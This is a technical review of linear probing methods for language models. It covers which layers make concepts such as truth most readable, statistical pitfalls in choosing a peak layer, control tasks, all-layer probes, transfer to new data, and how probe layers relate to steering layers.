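The truth peak falls inside the range for the switch at all four sizes, and well before the logit lens approaches the final prediction. This is the closest match between a probe peak and any of the proposed boundaries. However, the comparison covers only four models from one family, and the ranges are wide. In addition, Hu and colleagues measured instruction-tuned models, while Wu and Wei probed base models.

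The switch can't explain why different concepts peak at different depths. Hu and colleagues found that the switch didn't consistently come later for harder problems, and Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers for questions with more steps. Yet Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of harder statements becomes readable in later layers. These findings can all be right, because the first two studies measured the work of the whole network and the third measured the depth at which one answer became available. Where a curve starts probably depends on the concept, while its decline depends on a change that affects the whole network.

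### Which explanations predict a constant relative depth?

The shift towards next-token prediction doesn't by itself imply that readability peaks at the same relative depth in models of different sizes. If the shift took a fixed number of layers, the peak would always be the same number of layers from the output, but in Qwen2.5 that distance varies with model size. The logit lens results in the table also approach the final prediction somewhat later in larger models, which would suggest that the peak moves closer to the last layer as models grow.

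The compression account fits the evidence on model size less well. *Layer by Layer* found that entropy dips more deeply in larger Pythia models, from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, and took this as a further reason for middle layers to do well. If deeper dips gave middle layers a bigger advantage, the last layer should fall further behind as models grow. But the last layer's disadvantage is smaller in Wu and Wei's larger Qwen models. It is unclear what intrinsic dimension implies about size, because the main comparison used five models with the same number of layers. Of those five, the models that predicted text better had earlier peaks in dimension, which might mean an earlier onset in better models.

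A constant relative depth follows most directly from Csordás and colleagues' suggestion that a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. They tested it by training a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth. This matters for probes because, if h_large ≈ A · h_small for some matrix A, then

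w · h_large ≈ (Aᵀw) · h_small

If a linear map A takes the small model's activations to the large model's, the probe Aᵀw can read in the small model anything that a linear probe w can read in the large one. If such maps were accurate enough, the two models' readability curves would line up when plotted against relative depth. Wu and Wei found that truth was most linearly readable at layer 18 of 28 in the 1.5B model and at layer 31 in the 48-layer model, where the same relative depth is layer 30.9.

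The agreement is striking, but Csordás and colleagues trained maps for only one pair of models. Independently trained models from different families also seem to go through similar stages in the same order, though not always at the same relative depth. According to *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025), layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B groups texts much as layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B does, and layer 30 of Llama corresponds to layer 40 of Gemma. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the later two layers are at almost the same relative depth (0.94 and 0.95), but the earlier two are at 0.31 and 0.48.

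Stretching also describes the pattern more than it explains it, since the reason training would spread the same work over more layers remains unclear. It has at least one exception, Qwen3-32B, in which Csordás and colleagues found that the early layers hardly build on one another and that the model starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64. They saw nothing like this in the 8B and 14B versions. This might explain why *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* found a later peak for hallucination in the 32B model than in the 8B one. If so, the peak depends on where a model combines information across tokens, and its relative depth will stay constant across a model family only if the larger models do this at the same relative depth as the smaller ones.

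## How much of the measured peak comes from the method?

The exact depth of a reported peak often depends as much on the method as on the model. When many layers score almost equally well, which one scores highest is a matter of chance, and changing the token, metric or test data can move the peak far from its original layer. The search affects the peak's height less, because picking the best of several layers usually inflates the score only slightly. But a high score can still reflect the words in the text rather than anything the model has computed from them.

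### Layers that nearly tie

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason through moral dilemmas in four steps. For each step, another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism. A linear probe at the step's last token then tried to predict this division. Its score was the KL divergence

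D = Σ yₖ log(yₖ / ŷₖ)

where yₖ is the share of points that theory k received and ŷₖ is the probe's prediction. Zero is perfect.

The best layer was 63 of 81 in Llama (78% of the depth) and 17 of 81 in Qwen (21%). Both models have 80 layers, so the count of 81 probably includes the embedding. Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama may encode moral reasoning near the output, while Qwen may establish it early and refine it later.

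The scores are weak evidence for that contrast. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers scored within 0.005 of the best layer, and layer 50 was less than 0.001 worse than layer 63. In Qwen, 14 layers scored within 0.005 of its best. The test set had only 75 dilemmas. Each model also processed its own reasoning, so the two probes used different texts.

The probe's training also failed at 23 of Qwen's layers, all from layer 57 onward. The divergence at these layers rose above 1, reaching 11.77 at layer 78, whereas predicting the average division for each step without using the activations would have given a divergence of 0.165. Huang and colleagues rightly exclude these layers from their claims, but they could therefore hardly have found a late peak in Qwen if there was one.

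### Nine equal layers

A made-up example shows how easily chance can pick a winner. Suppose that nine layers all have a true accuracy of 0.90, and we test each probe on 1,000 statements. The standard error of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1000) ≈ 0.0095

If the nine probes made independent errors, the best score would average 0.914, about 1.5 standard errors too high. Each layer would be equally likely to score highest, so repeating the test with new statements would produce a different "peak layer" eight times out of nine.

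Real probes make correlated errors across layers, because they are tested on the same statements and some statements are hard at every layer. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the best-scoring layer's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by an average of 0.006, rather than the 0.014 expected with independent errors. The reported accuracy is then nearly right, but the choice of layer is just as arbitrary.

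Testing the probes on the same statements makes it easier to compare two particular layers. Suppose layer A's probe gets 910 of 1,000 statements right and layer B's gets 900. If we treat these as separate samples, the difference in accuracy is 0.010 with a standard error of 0.013, so it could easily be chance. But if the probes disagree on only 14 statements, and A's is right on 12 of them, the standard error of the difference is about √14 / 1000 = 0.0037, and the difference is 2.7 standard errors. A paired comparison can therefore detect a real difference that separate error bars would hide. It still needs a stricter threshold when A was picked as the best of many layers, because its high score is then partly due to luck.

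### How much does picking the best layer inflate its score?

Selection optimism is the overestimate that comes from choosing the best layer and reporting its score on the same test data. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, measured it in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on eleven spelling tasks, such as naming a word's last letter. They split the data into three parts, chose a layer using two of them and scored it on the third. Choosing and scoring the layer on the same data instead raised the reported accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

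The true figure could be somewhat higher. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the layer for one part of the data using scores from probes partly trained on that same part.

They probed twelve evenly spaced layers in every model, which makes comparisons between sizes fairer. Probing every layer would give an 80-layer model more chances of a lucky score than a 24-layer one, which could make the larger model look slightly better by chance. With twelve layers each, the overestimate from picking the best layer did not tend to be larger in deeper models.

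Nested cross-validation removes the remaining leak. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it to test a probe that predicts, from the last token of the prompt, whether Qwen3-4B will solve a programming task. For each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco set aside a fifth of the 444 tasks, chose the layer and the penalty on large weights by cross-validation within the rest, then scored that choice once on the tasks set aside. AUROC averaged 0.881 across the splits. The table shows how often each layer was chosen.

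| Layer (of 36) | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In a separate sweep, the cross-validated AUROCs of these eight layers differed by at most 0.005, with the highest (0.878) at layer 30 and the lowest at the last two layers. Every layer ranked first in at least two of the 50 splits, and the most frequent winner ranked first in fewer than a third of them. Reporting these counts is much more informative than reporting only that the peak is at layer 30. The counts probably understate the uncertainty, because all 50 splits draw on the same 444 tasks.

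Di Cicco also recorded only the model's top eight layers, reasoning that readability tends to rise with depth and citing Alain and Bengio's work on image classifiers. The scores are highest at the lower end of this range, so the model's real peak could easily be below layer 29.

### What would the best layer score by luck?

A permutation test estimates how high the best layer would score if the labels were unrelated to the model's activations. Vicidomini applied one to 45 pairs of true and false statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The test randomly swaps "true" and "false" within each pair, repeats the whole analysis, including the search over layers, and records the highest AUROC. Over 200 repeats, the highest AUROC averaged 0.588, with a 95th percentile of 0.664. With the real labels, the highest AUROC was 0.938, so luck in choosing a layer can't explain the result.

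On this dataset, an AUROC of 0.62 at the best layer can easily arise by chance. Without the test, one might compare that score with 0.5 and mistake it for a weak signal. The test matters most for weak probes, like those Roy and colleagues trained on trivia questions.

However, the test can't locate the peak. It shows that some layer carries the label, but it can't show that layer 16 is better than layer 15. It would also be an overcorrection to lower 0.938 by 0.088, the amount by which the average lucky score exceeds 0.5. Scores near 1 vary less than scores near 0.5, so picking the highest score inflates it less.

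### A leak can create an early peak

Acharya and colleagues found a more serious error while developing their tests. In an early version, the probe had to name the most common letter in a word, and the dataset contained only about 100 words. When they split the examples at random, the same word could appear in both the training and test data. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy peaked at 1.000 at layer 2.

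When they kept the test words out of the training data, accuracy fell to 0.358, against 0.309 for always guessing the commonest answer. That result was misleading too, because the probe had only about 26 words to learn from in each split. With a list of 6,000 words, and test words still held out, accuracy was 0.845 against 0.256 for guessing. (The versions also differed in the number of examples and in which layers they covered.)

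The leak probably affected the depth of the peak as well as its height. A probe that can memorize the answer for each word only needs to recognize the word, which is often easiest near the input. An unexpectedly early peak is therefore a reason to check whether the same words, people or facts appear in both the training and test sets.

### Which token, and how many?

Averaging activations over all tokens can make a concept readable at the embedding layer, before the model's layers have processed the text. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect ambition in short texts. A language model wrote the texts in pairs with similar sentence structures. In one pair, for example, one person aims for a million followers and another asks followers to look at something. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token scored about 50% at the embedding layer,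 81% at layer 1 and 91% at layer 15. A probe on the average over all tokens already scored 87% at the embedding layer.

At that layer the average depends only on which tokens occur and how often, the same problem that affected Manek's early peaks. Most of the labels can therefore be predicted from the words alone. A simple reading of both the averaged and last-token curves is that attention in the first layer starts to bring clues from the words to the last token. Someone who saw only one curve might instead conclude that the model recognizes ambition at depth 0 (from the averaged curve) or that the first layer works it out (from the last-token curve).

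Averaging does worse on long texts. Abdelwahab and colleagues also wrote 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences showed ambition. The last-token probe's output rose at those sentences and fell after them, but a running average over the whole story did not show this pattern.

The best way to read a word also depends on which of its tokens hold the information. Acharya and colleagues could read a word's last letter better from its last token, but its first letter better from the average over its tokens. Tikhomirova and Wulff tested 58 properties of words, such as pleasantness, and found later and sharper peaks when they presented words alone than in sentences. The difference was about as large as the differences between models. Two papers could therefore report different peaks for the same model if they used different methods.

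Code can also read the wrong token without anyone noticing. When researchers process several prompts at once, they pad the shorter ones to the same length. Acharya and colleagues' first code assumed the padding came at the end, but Gemma-2's comes at the start, so the code read the wrong position. They found the error because Gemma-2-9B appeared to name a word's first letter correctly only 10% of the time, but was right every time when they ran the prompts one by one.

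### Easy data hide the peak

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B questions that call for deduction, induction or abduction (choosing the best explanation), with each type taken from a different benchmark. Probes told the three types apart with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40. This is little evidence that they detected the type of reasoning, because a probe for the source benchmark would have exactly the same labels. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and layout, and one offers two answer choices instead of four, so the probes could have relied on those differences.

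Sahoo and colleagues then removed from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to chance, and they conclude that the probe had detected only the format. The result does not establish this, because each reasoning type in these data corresponds to one benchmark. Removing the benchmark's identity therefore also removes the reasoning type, and accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly. A fair test would need questions of all three types in the same format.

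The peak at layer 32, 80% of the way through the network, is no more informative. Accuracy rose with depth until it reached 100%, and layer 32 may simply be the first layer where it did. When several layers score 100%, software that picks the highest score has to break the tie, often by taking the first. The best layer was similarly arbitrary for the generated facts in Aiersilan's hallucination study.

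A ceiling on probe accuracy can also produce a false trend with model size. Acharya and colleagues compared how often a probe could read a word's last letter with how often the model answered correctly. The gap shrank from 0.42 in the smallest models to 0.01 in the largest, and its correlation with size was −0.81. But probe accuracy was 0.99 to 1.00 in the largest models, so the gap could shrink as the models' own accuracy rose because probe accuracy had almost no room to rise with it. On a log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 1, the correlation was only −0.31 and could easily have been due to chance.

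### Control tasks and selectivity

A layer may also score well because a probe can memorize labels there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this with a second task that has meaningless labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog" might always be a verb, in both the training and the test sentences. No knowledge of grammar helps, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing words and memorizing their tags. Then

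selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested ELMo, an older recurrent language model with two main layers, and a version with untrained recurrent layers. The scores are percentages for a linear probe, and the control accuracy can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Activations from | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
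| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer has higher accuracy but lower selectivity than the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, and that knowing the word helps a lot in guessing its part of speech. Results from the untrained network support this explanation, because it nearly matches the second layer on real tags and is the best of the three for memorizing random ones.

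The reversal doesn't always occur. In another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, their simplest probe was more accurate on the first layer (89.7% against 84.5%) and also slightly more selective (6.7 against 6.2).

Selectivity can also bias the estimate of where a concept is most readable. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are too unlike language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the ideal solution is to memorize each word's tag. A layer can therefore gain selectivity by making words harder to identify, without representing grammar any better. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes scoring a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This score penalizes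 probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule, and it removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

A control task is useful only if it tests for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning will succeed in a patching test. Activations from early positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average.

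Abdelwahab and colleagues used a weaker control. They trained probes on random labels and tested them on the real ones, and accuracy fell to about 50% at every layer. Any probe trained on random labels should score about 50%, even one that only counts words, so this control can't show whether the 87% accuracy at the embedding layer reflects anything more than word counts.

Subtracting a control score can move the peak. Tikhomirova and Wulff used probes trained on shuffled labels as a control. These probes had negative R² on new words, as low as −0.58, so subtracting their R² raises the score, and raises it most at the layers where the probe overfits noise the most. In the five models related to BERT, the last fifth of the network contained 7% of the best layers with the control subtracted and 30% by plain R². In the five text generators, it contained under 1% by either measure.

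### Minimal pairs and word-only baselines

Minimal pairs control for topic and template in the dataset itself. For example, "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" share both, so a probe can't use either to tell them apart. Vicidomini changes a content word instead of adding "not", because negation has its own direction in the activations and also shifts the position of every later token. Both sentences of a pair must be in the same set, training or test, or the probe can learn about the topic from one and use it on the other.

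Even careful matching can leave clues in the words, so it helps to measure how well the words predict the answer without the model. In Acharya and colleagues' task, the answer was the number of times a letter occurs in a word. Long words tend to have higher counts, and predictions from length alone were right 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common count. Probes beat the best prediction from the word alone in only two of the 16 models.

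Balancing the lengths didn't fix this. The letter in the question was still a clue to the answer, since about half of the questions with an answer of three were about "e". The number of repeated letters in the word was also a clue. With those balanced too, the probes beat the word-only prediction in 14 of the 16 models.

The relevant clue can be the length of the prompt rather than a word. In Di Cicco's study, length alone predicted whether the code would work, with an AUROC of 0.657. The probe still reached 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations, so most of its signal came from something else.

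### What to report along with a peak

Much of this is cheap to report, because it reuses activations and predictions that a layer sweep already produces. A paper that names a peak layer should give:

- **The whole curve.** This includes the embedding layer, which shows what the probe can do before any processing, and any layers where the probe failed to train.
- **An interval of near-best layers.** One way to get it is to resample the test items many times and record which layer wins each time. Paired statements, or several questions about one text, should stay together in the resampling.
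- **The token.** Readers need to know whether the probe reads the last word, a full stop, the end of a chat template or an average, and what text comes before it.
- **The selection procedure.** The paper should say how many layers it searched and which data chose the winner, and give a score on data that had no part in the choice.
- **A word-only baseline.** It should use the same training and test split as the probe, along with any other obvious clue, such as length.

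## Which layer should one probe in a new model?

The right layer depends on what the probe is for. For classifying text similar to the training data, a layer about 60% of the way through the model is a good first guess, and a short sweep over layers will often find a somewhat better one. If the probe has to work on unfamiliar data, the layer should be chosen by how well the probe does on such data. Probe scores are a poor guide to where to intervene to change a model's behaviour, so it is better to test the intervention itself at several layers.

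### A fixed layer for familiar data

The best evidence for a rule of thumb comes from Odonnat and colleagues, who tested nine models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages. At eight points inside each layer, they averaged each text's activations over all tokens except special markers and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. This took more than 54,000 probe evaluations.

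They then looked for the layer and point with the highest accuracy in each model, averaged over the tasks. The best depth was between 50% and 70%, with a mean of 60%. In eight of the nine models, the best point was the output of the second normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream after attention has added its output and before the feedforward network processes it.

The table gives accuracy on the last layer's residual stream in percent, followed by the gain in percentage points from probing elsewhere.

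| Model | Last layer | Residual stream at 60% | Second normalisation at 60% | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 | +4.1 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
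| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 | +2.8 |

Where one reads within a layer can matter more than which layer one chooses. Reading the second normalisation step at 60% depth gained 2.44 points on average, or 86% of what the best combination gained. Reading the residual stream at the same depth gained only about half a point. Even the best layer of the residual stream recovered only 39% of the possible gain, so sweeping every layer of the residual stream did worse than reading the second normalisation step at 60% depth.

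The reason may have to do with averaging. In many current models, the normalisation step computes

norm(h) = g ⊙ h / rms(h)

where rms(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, and g is a list of weights that multiply the entries one by one. The weights are the same for every token, so a linear probe could learn them by itself. Dividing by rms(h) is different, because it gives all the tokens similar lengths. If one token's vector is 100 times as long as another's, it has 100 times the weight in a plain average, but about the same weight after normalisation. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights is also sensitive to the scale of its inputs. Neither explanation has a direct test behind it. If averaging is the main reason, a probe on a single token would gain less from reading the normalised vector.

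The 60% rule also has an advantage in this comparison that it won't have on a new model. Odonnat and colleagues chose both the depth and the point after seeing the test results of these nine models, then measured the gain on the same results. Using the same choice for all nine models makes a lucky result less likely than choosing separately for each, but a fair test would apply the rule to other models. The rule also helps on average but not in every case. It improved accuracy in 168 of the 216 pairs of model and task, and made no difference or did harm in the other 48.

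### One layer or all of them?

Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to give the probe the activations from every layer at once. The residual stream is a running total, so this lets the probe weigh each layer's contribution separately. With hₖ = h₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δₖ,

w₁·h₁ + … + w_L·h_L = v₁·(h₀ + Δ₁) + v₂·Δ₂ + … + v_L·Δ_L

where vⱼ = wⱼ + … + w_L. If layer 20 writes something useful and layer 30 buries it under other information, an all-layer probe can still read what layer 20 wrote. The price is L times as many weights to fit, which takes more labels.

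Wu and Wei measured how many more. They compared their last-token probe, which reads one layer, with a probe that reads all layers at every token and takes the highest smoothed score in the text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the first has 3,584 weights and the second 100,352. They describe the error of both probes for truth with the formula

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × r

where the floor is the lowest error the probe can reach on that model, and r is the share of the distance from chance to the floor that remains. With D labels and a model of N billion parameters, r = 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N) for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5. The last-token probe has the same form, but with 304 in place of 3,400 and every term raised to the power 0.61. So it gets close to its floor with far fewer labels, but for Qwen2.5-32B its floor is higher, at a predicted 0.077 against 0.065.

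Putting these constants into the formula for the 32B model gives the following errors. (They are calculations, and the formula misses the measured errors by 0.025 to 0.030 on average.)

| Labels | Last-token probe, one layer | All-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.094 | 0.089 |
| 100,000 | 0.081 | 0.068 |

For this model, the two measured curves crossed at 9,100 labels. The crossing point varies between models and tasks, so a rule of using one layer with fewer than 10,000 labels and all layers with more is only moderately reliable. In a random sample of cases, the rule picked the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 68% of the time, compared with 61% for always using all layers. Fitting the formula to smaller models of the same family raised the success rate to 82%.

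This comparison can't show how much the extra layers help, because the all-layer probe also reads every token. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, changed only the layers. Their probes predict how many more tokens a model will write before it finishes its answer. When Qwen3-4B solved school maths problems, the error of single-layer probes fell through the middle of the network and levelled off at around 80 tokens in the top third. A probe on all the layers together had a lower error than any single-layer probe. The training set had 7,473 problems, with a label at nearly every token of the answers. The result therefore fits the pattern that all-layer probes do better when labels are plentiful, though it comes from only one model and one task.

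With fewer labels, the benefit is less consistent. Huq and colleagues had about 5,000 examples to train their probe for whether documents answer a question. Joining all the layers left validation accuracy unchanged at 0.90 in Granite-3.1-8B and 0.91 in Qwen3-4B, but raised it from 0.73 to 0.78 in OLMo-2-1B. Joining only the three best layers of OLMo-2-1B raised it slightly further, to 0.80, though this is probably a little too high because they chose those layers using the same validation data. Joining three layers may be a sensible compromise for someone with a few thousand labels and a small model.

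### Choosing a layer for new data

A probe's accuracy on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on poorly predicts its accuracy on other kinds. The early-layer truth probes that ranked false negated statements above true ones were near-perfect on affirmative statements, so someone choosing a layer by accuracy on affirmative statements could easily have picked one of those layers.

The remedy is to choose the layer by its transfer score. Suppose we have labelled statements of m kinds, such as geography, word meanings and company histories, some of them negated. At each layer k, we train a probe on all kinds but one, score it on the one left out, and repeat this for every kind. The transfer score is the average

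T(k) = (1/m) × Σⱼ AUROC(k, trained without kind j, tested on kind j)

and we choose the layer where it is highest. If a single bad failure would be costly, the lowest of the m scores is a better criterion than the average. For example, layer 24 might have an AUROC of 0.99 on familiar statements and a transfer score of 0.62, while layer 40 has 0.98 and 0.90. Layer 24 wins the usual comparison by 0.01 and would be a bad choice. At least one more kind of data should stay out of this process entirely, so that it can serve as the final test.

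Evidence is mixed on whether earlier or later layers transfer better. Later layers are better for negated statements. But in image models, Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs, tested them on versions with blur, snow or noise, and found that the best layer moved towards the input as the corruption got worse. Image corruption has no close counterpart in text, so this result is a reason to measure transfer in language models rather than to expect early layers to do well.

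Choosing a good layer can't make up for narrow training data. Merzouk and colleagues trained some probes on artificial tasks, in which the model counted up or down to a given number, and others on ordinary questions. They tested each probe on datasets it hadn't been trained on. The probes trained on ordinary questions did better than always guessing the new dataset's median in 29 of 44 cases, and those trained on counting did so in 2 of 28. All the probes read every layer, so a bad choice of layer can't explain the difference. In the counting tasks, the number in the prompt fixes the length of the answer, so a probe can succeed by reading that number.

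A probe can also score low on new data either because the concept is harder to read there or because the probe's direction doesn't carry over. Huq and colleagues separated these two causes for long prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, a probe trained on prompts with five documents was right 84% of the time on prompts of that length and 68% of the time on prompts with twenty documents. A probe trained on twenty-document prompts was right only 72% of the time on them, so most of the drop came from the concept being harder to read in the longer prompts. Even a few hundred labeled examples of the new data are useful for this check, and repeating it at several layers shows whether another layer would help.

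### Why the most readable layer may be the wrong one to change

People also use probe directions to change what a model does. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model is running, for example to make it more truthful. It is tempting to do this at the layer with the best probe score, but that score and the effect of steering depend on different parts of the network. The activations at layer k are the product of the layers up to k, so nothing after layer k affects a probe there. If we add a small vector αv at layer k, the change in some output score f is approximately

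change in f ≈ α × (∇ₖf · v)

where ∇ₖf is the gradient of f with respect to the activations at layer k. This gradient depends on what the later layers do with those activations. A concept can be perfectly readable at a layer after which the model makes no further use of it, in which case ∇ₖf · v is close to zero. Release dates at the title of a song or film, in the later layers of Llama-2-7B, are an example.

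Steering may also have to happen at an earlier layer than the one where the result becomes readable. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tests steering vectors for tasks such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the mean activation at the end of prompts that include worked examples of the task, minus the mean for prompts without examples. Adding it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model do the task. Steering often worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32.

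Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and counted steering or reading as successful if accuracy was above 10%. Both worked in 58 of the 72 task-model pairs, only steering in 10, only reading in 3, and neither in 1. In the most striking case, adding the steering vector at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B made the model name the right capital 88% of the time, but reading from any layer placed that capital among the ten most likely tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts.

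These results are weaker evidence against probing than they seem. Nadaf read the answers with the logit lens, which favours late layers, and applied it to the model without steering. The 5.6% figure comes from layer 32, the last one, where the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so it mainly shows that the model wasn't about to write the capital as its next word until Nadaf added the vector. When Nadaf trained nonlinear probes instead, they recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases where only steering had worked. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe was at layer 2, close to where steering worked, although the test covered only about 18 countries.

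The steering vector and the logit lens also differ in what they target: the vector sets the task, and the lens is used to look for the answer. A model has to identify the task before it can compute the answer, so it makes sense that the best layer for setting the task is many layers earlier. This gap doesn't measure how far apart the best layers are for reading and changing the same concept.

Huang and colleagues compared the best layers for reading and steering for one concept, the mix of ethical theories in a model's reasoning. They estimated that steering would reduce switching between theories most at layer 6 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 1 in Qwen2.5-72B, while the concept was most readable at layer 63 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen. They got these estimates by adding a vector to stored activations and checking how the probe at the same layer responded, without running the model. The estimates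 therefore leave out the effect of later layers, which determine whether steering works. They also used the same vector, taken from the best probe layer, at every depth. As they acknowledge, this method can't show which layer is best for steering.

Merzouk and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B while it was writing by adding the part of their length probe for a given layer at that layer. At layer 24 of 32, varying the strength changed the average answer length smoothly from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. At layer 8, moderate steering meant to lengthen the answers shortened them. The same steering at layer 16 made 67% of answers reach the limit of 1,024 tokens.

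This seems to favour late layers, where the remaining length was also easiest to read in Qwen3-4B. But the pushes had the same absolute size at all three layers, and the residual stream usually gets longer with depth, so a push that is small relative to the activations at layer 24 may be large at layer 8. Dividing each push by the average length of the activations at its layer would make the comparison fairer. The experiment also didn't test a random vector, so some of the effect may not be specific to the probe's direction.

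The most readable layer can still be a workable place to intervene. At the layer where probes worked best, Huq and colleagues replaced the activation at the end of one prompt with the corresponding activation from a prompt with a different label. Probes at later layers then often gave the label of the prompt that supplied the new activation. In instruction-tuned models, they did so more than 70% of the time when an activation from a "no answer" or "conflicting answers" prompt replaced one from an "answer" prompt. By itself this is weak evidence that the model uses the information, because the residual stream would carry the swapped vector to the later probes anyway. The generated text is better evidence, since between 63% and 83% of the answers changed substantially and very few degenerated into nonsense.

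Swapping the whole vector, though, changes everything in it, not only the label that the probe reads. The swap also doesn't show whether other layers would have worked better. Huq and colleagues separately added a difference-of-means vector at one layer at a time and counted how often the model correctly declined to answer or reported a conflict. The effect was usually strongest in middle to late layers, roughly where the probes did well, but it came mainly from changing the feedforward network's output, not the residual stream. In Granite-3.1-8B, steering very late layers made the results worse.

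The best layer for steering may be near the best probe layer or many layers earlier. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour should therefore steer at five or ten layers spread over most of the network, scaling the steering vector to the norm of the activations, and judge the generated text. The evaluation should measure damage as well as success, since a vector that makes answers shorter could also make them wrong.

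### Finding a layer in an 80-layer model

Suppose we have a new 80-layer model and want to detect false statements with a probe on the last token of each statement. We have 10,000 labelled statements, in pairs of one true and one false. We put 7,000 in a training set, 1,000 in a selection set and 2,000 in a test set, keeping each pair in the same set. Huq and colleagues split their questions in the same proportions.

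The search starts with a coarse sweep from 40% to 85% of the depth. This range covers most of the peaks researchers have found for truth, and all of the best depths in the study behind the 60% rule. In this model, the range runs from layer 32 to layer 68, and testing every fourth layer takes ten probes. The figures below are invented, but their best layer is 64, the same layer Wu and Wei found to be best in the 80-layer Qwen2.5-72B.

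| Layer | Relative depth | Probe error on the selection set |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.40 | 0.151 |
| 36 | 0.45 | 0.128 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.109 |
| 44 | 0.55 | 0.095 |
| 48 | 0.60 | 0.085 |
| 52 | 0.65 | 0.077 |
| 56 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.065 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.062 |
| 68 | 0.85 | 0.064 |

If the lowest error had been at either end of the sweep (layer 32 or 68), the true minimum could have been outside the range, and we would have needed to extend the sweep in that direction. This can easily happen with other concepts. For instance, probes for an attacker's hidden instructions worked best near the input in one model and near the output in another.

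Next, we test the six layers from 61 to 67 that the coarse sweep skipped. Suppose their errors are all 0.063 or 0.064. With 1,000 statements in the selection set, each error is uncertain by about 0.008, so these differences are too small to rank the layers. The test is still useful because it shows that layer 64 lies on a plateau, where neighboring layers have similar errors. If layer 64 had been much better than layers 63 and 65, we would suspect a bug or chance.

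We then choose layer 64, train a new probe there on the training and selection sets together, and score it once on the test set. Choosing the layer doesn't make this score too optimistic, because we didn't use the test statements to choose it. Suppose the error is 0.064. If that is higher than we hoped and we try other layers on the same test set, we would need new test data for an unbiased score, because the test set would then have helped us choose the layer.

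The 60% rule would have put the probe at layer 48. Suppose a probe there has a test error (1 − AUROC) of 0.086. Of the million possible pairs of a true and a false test statement, it would rank 86,000 incorrectly, compared with 64,000 for the probe at layer 64. The layer 48 probe would therefore make about a third more errors, although its AUROC is only slightly lower (0.914 against 0.936).

How much error the rule adds in a real model depends on how the error varies across layers. In Qwen2.5-72B, using the last layer, which is also 16 layers from the best one, added 0.018 to the error, so an increase of around 0.02 is realistic. If the error barely varied across layers, the rule would add almost none.

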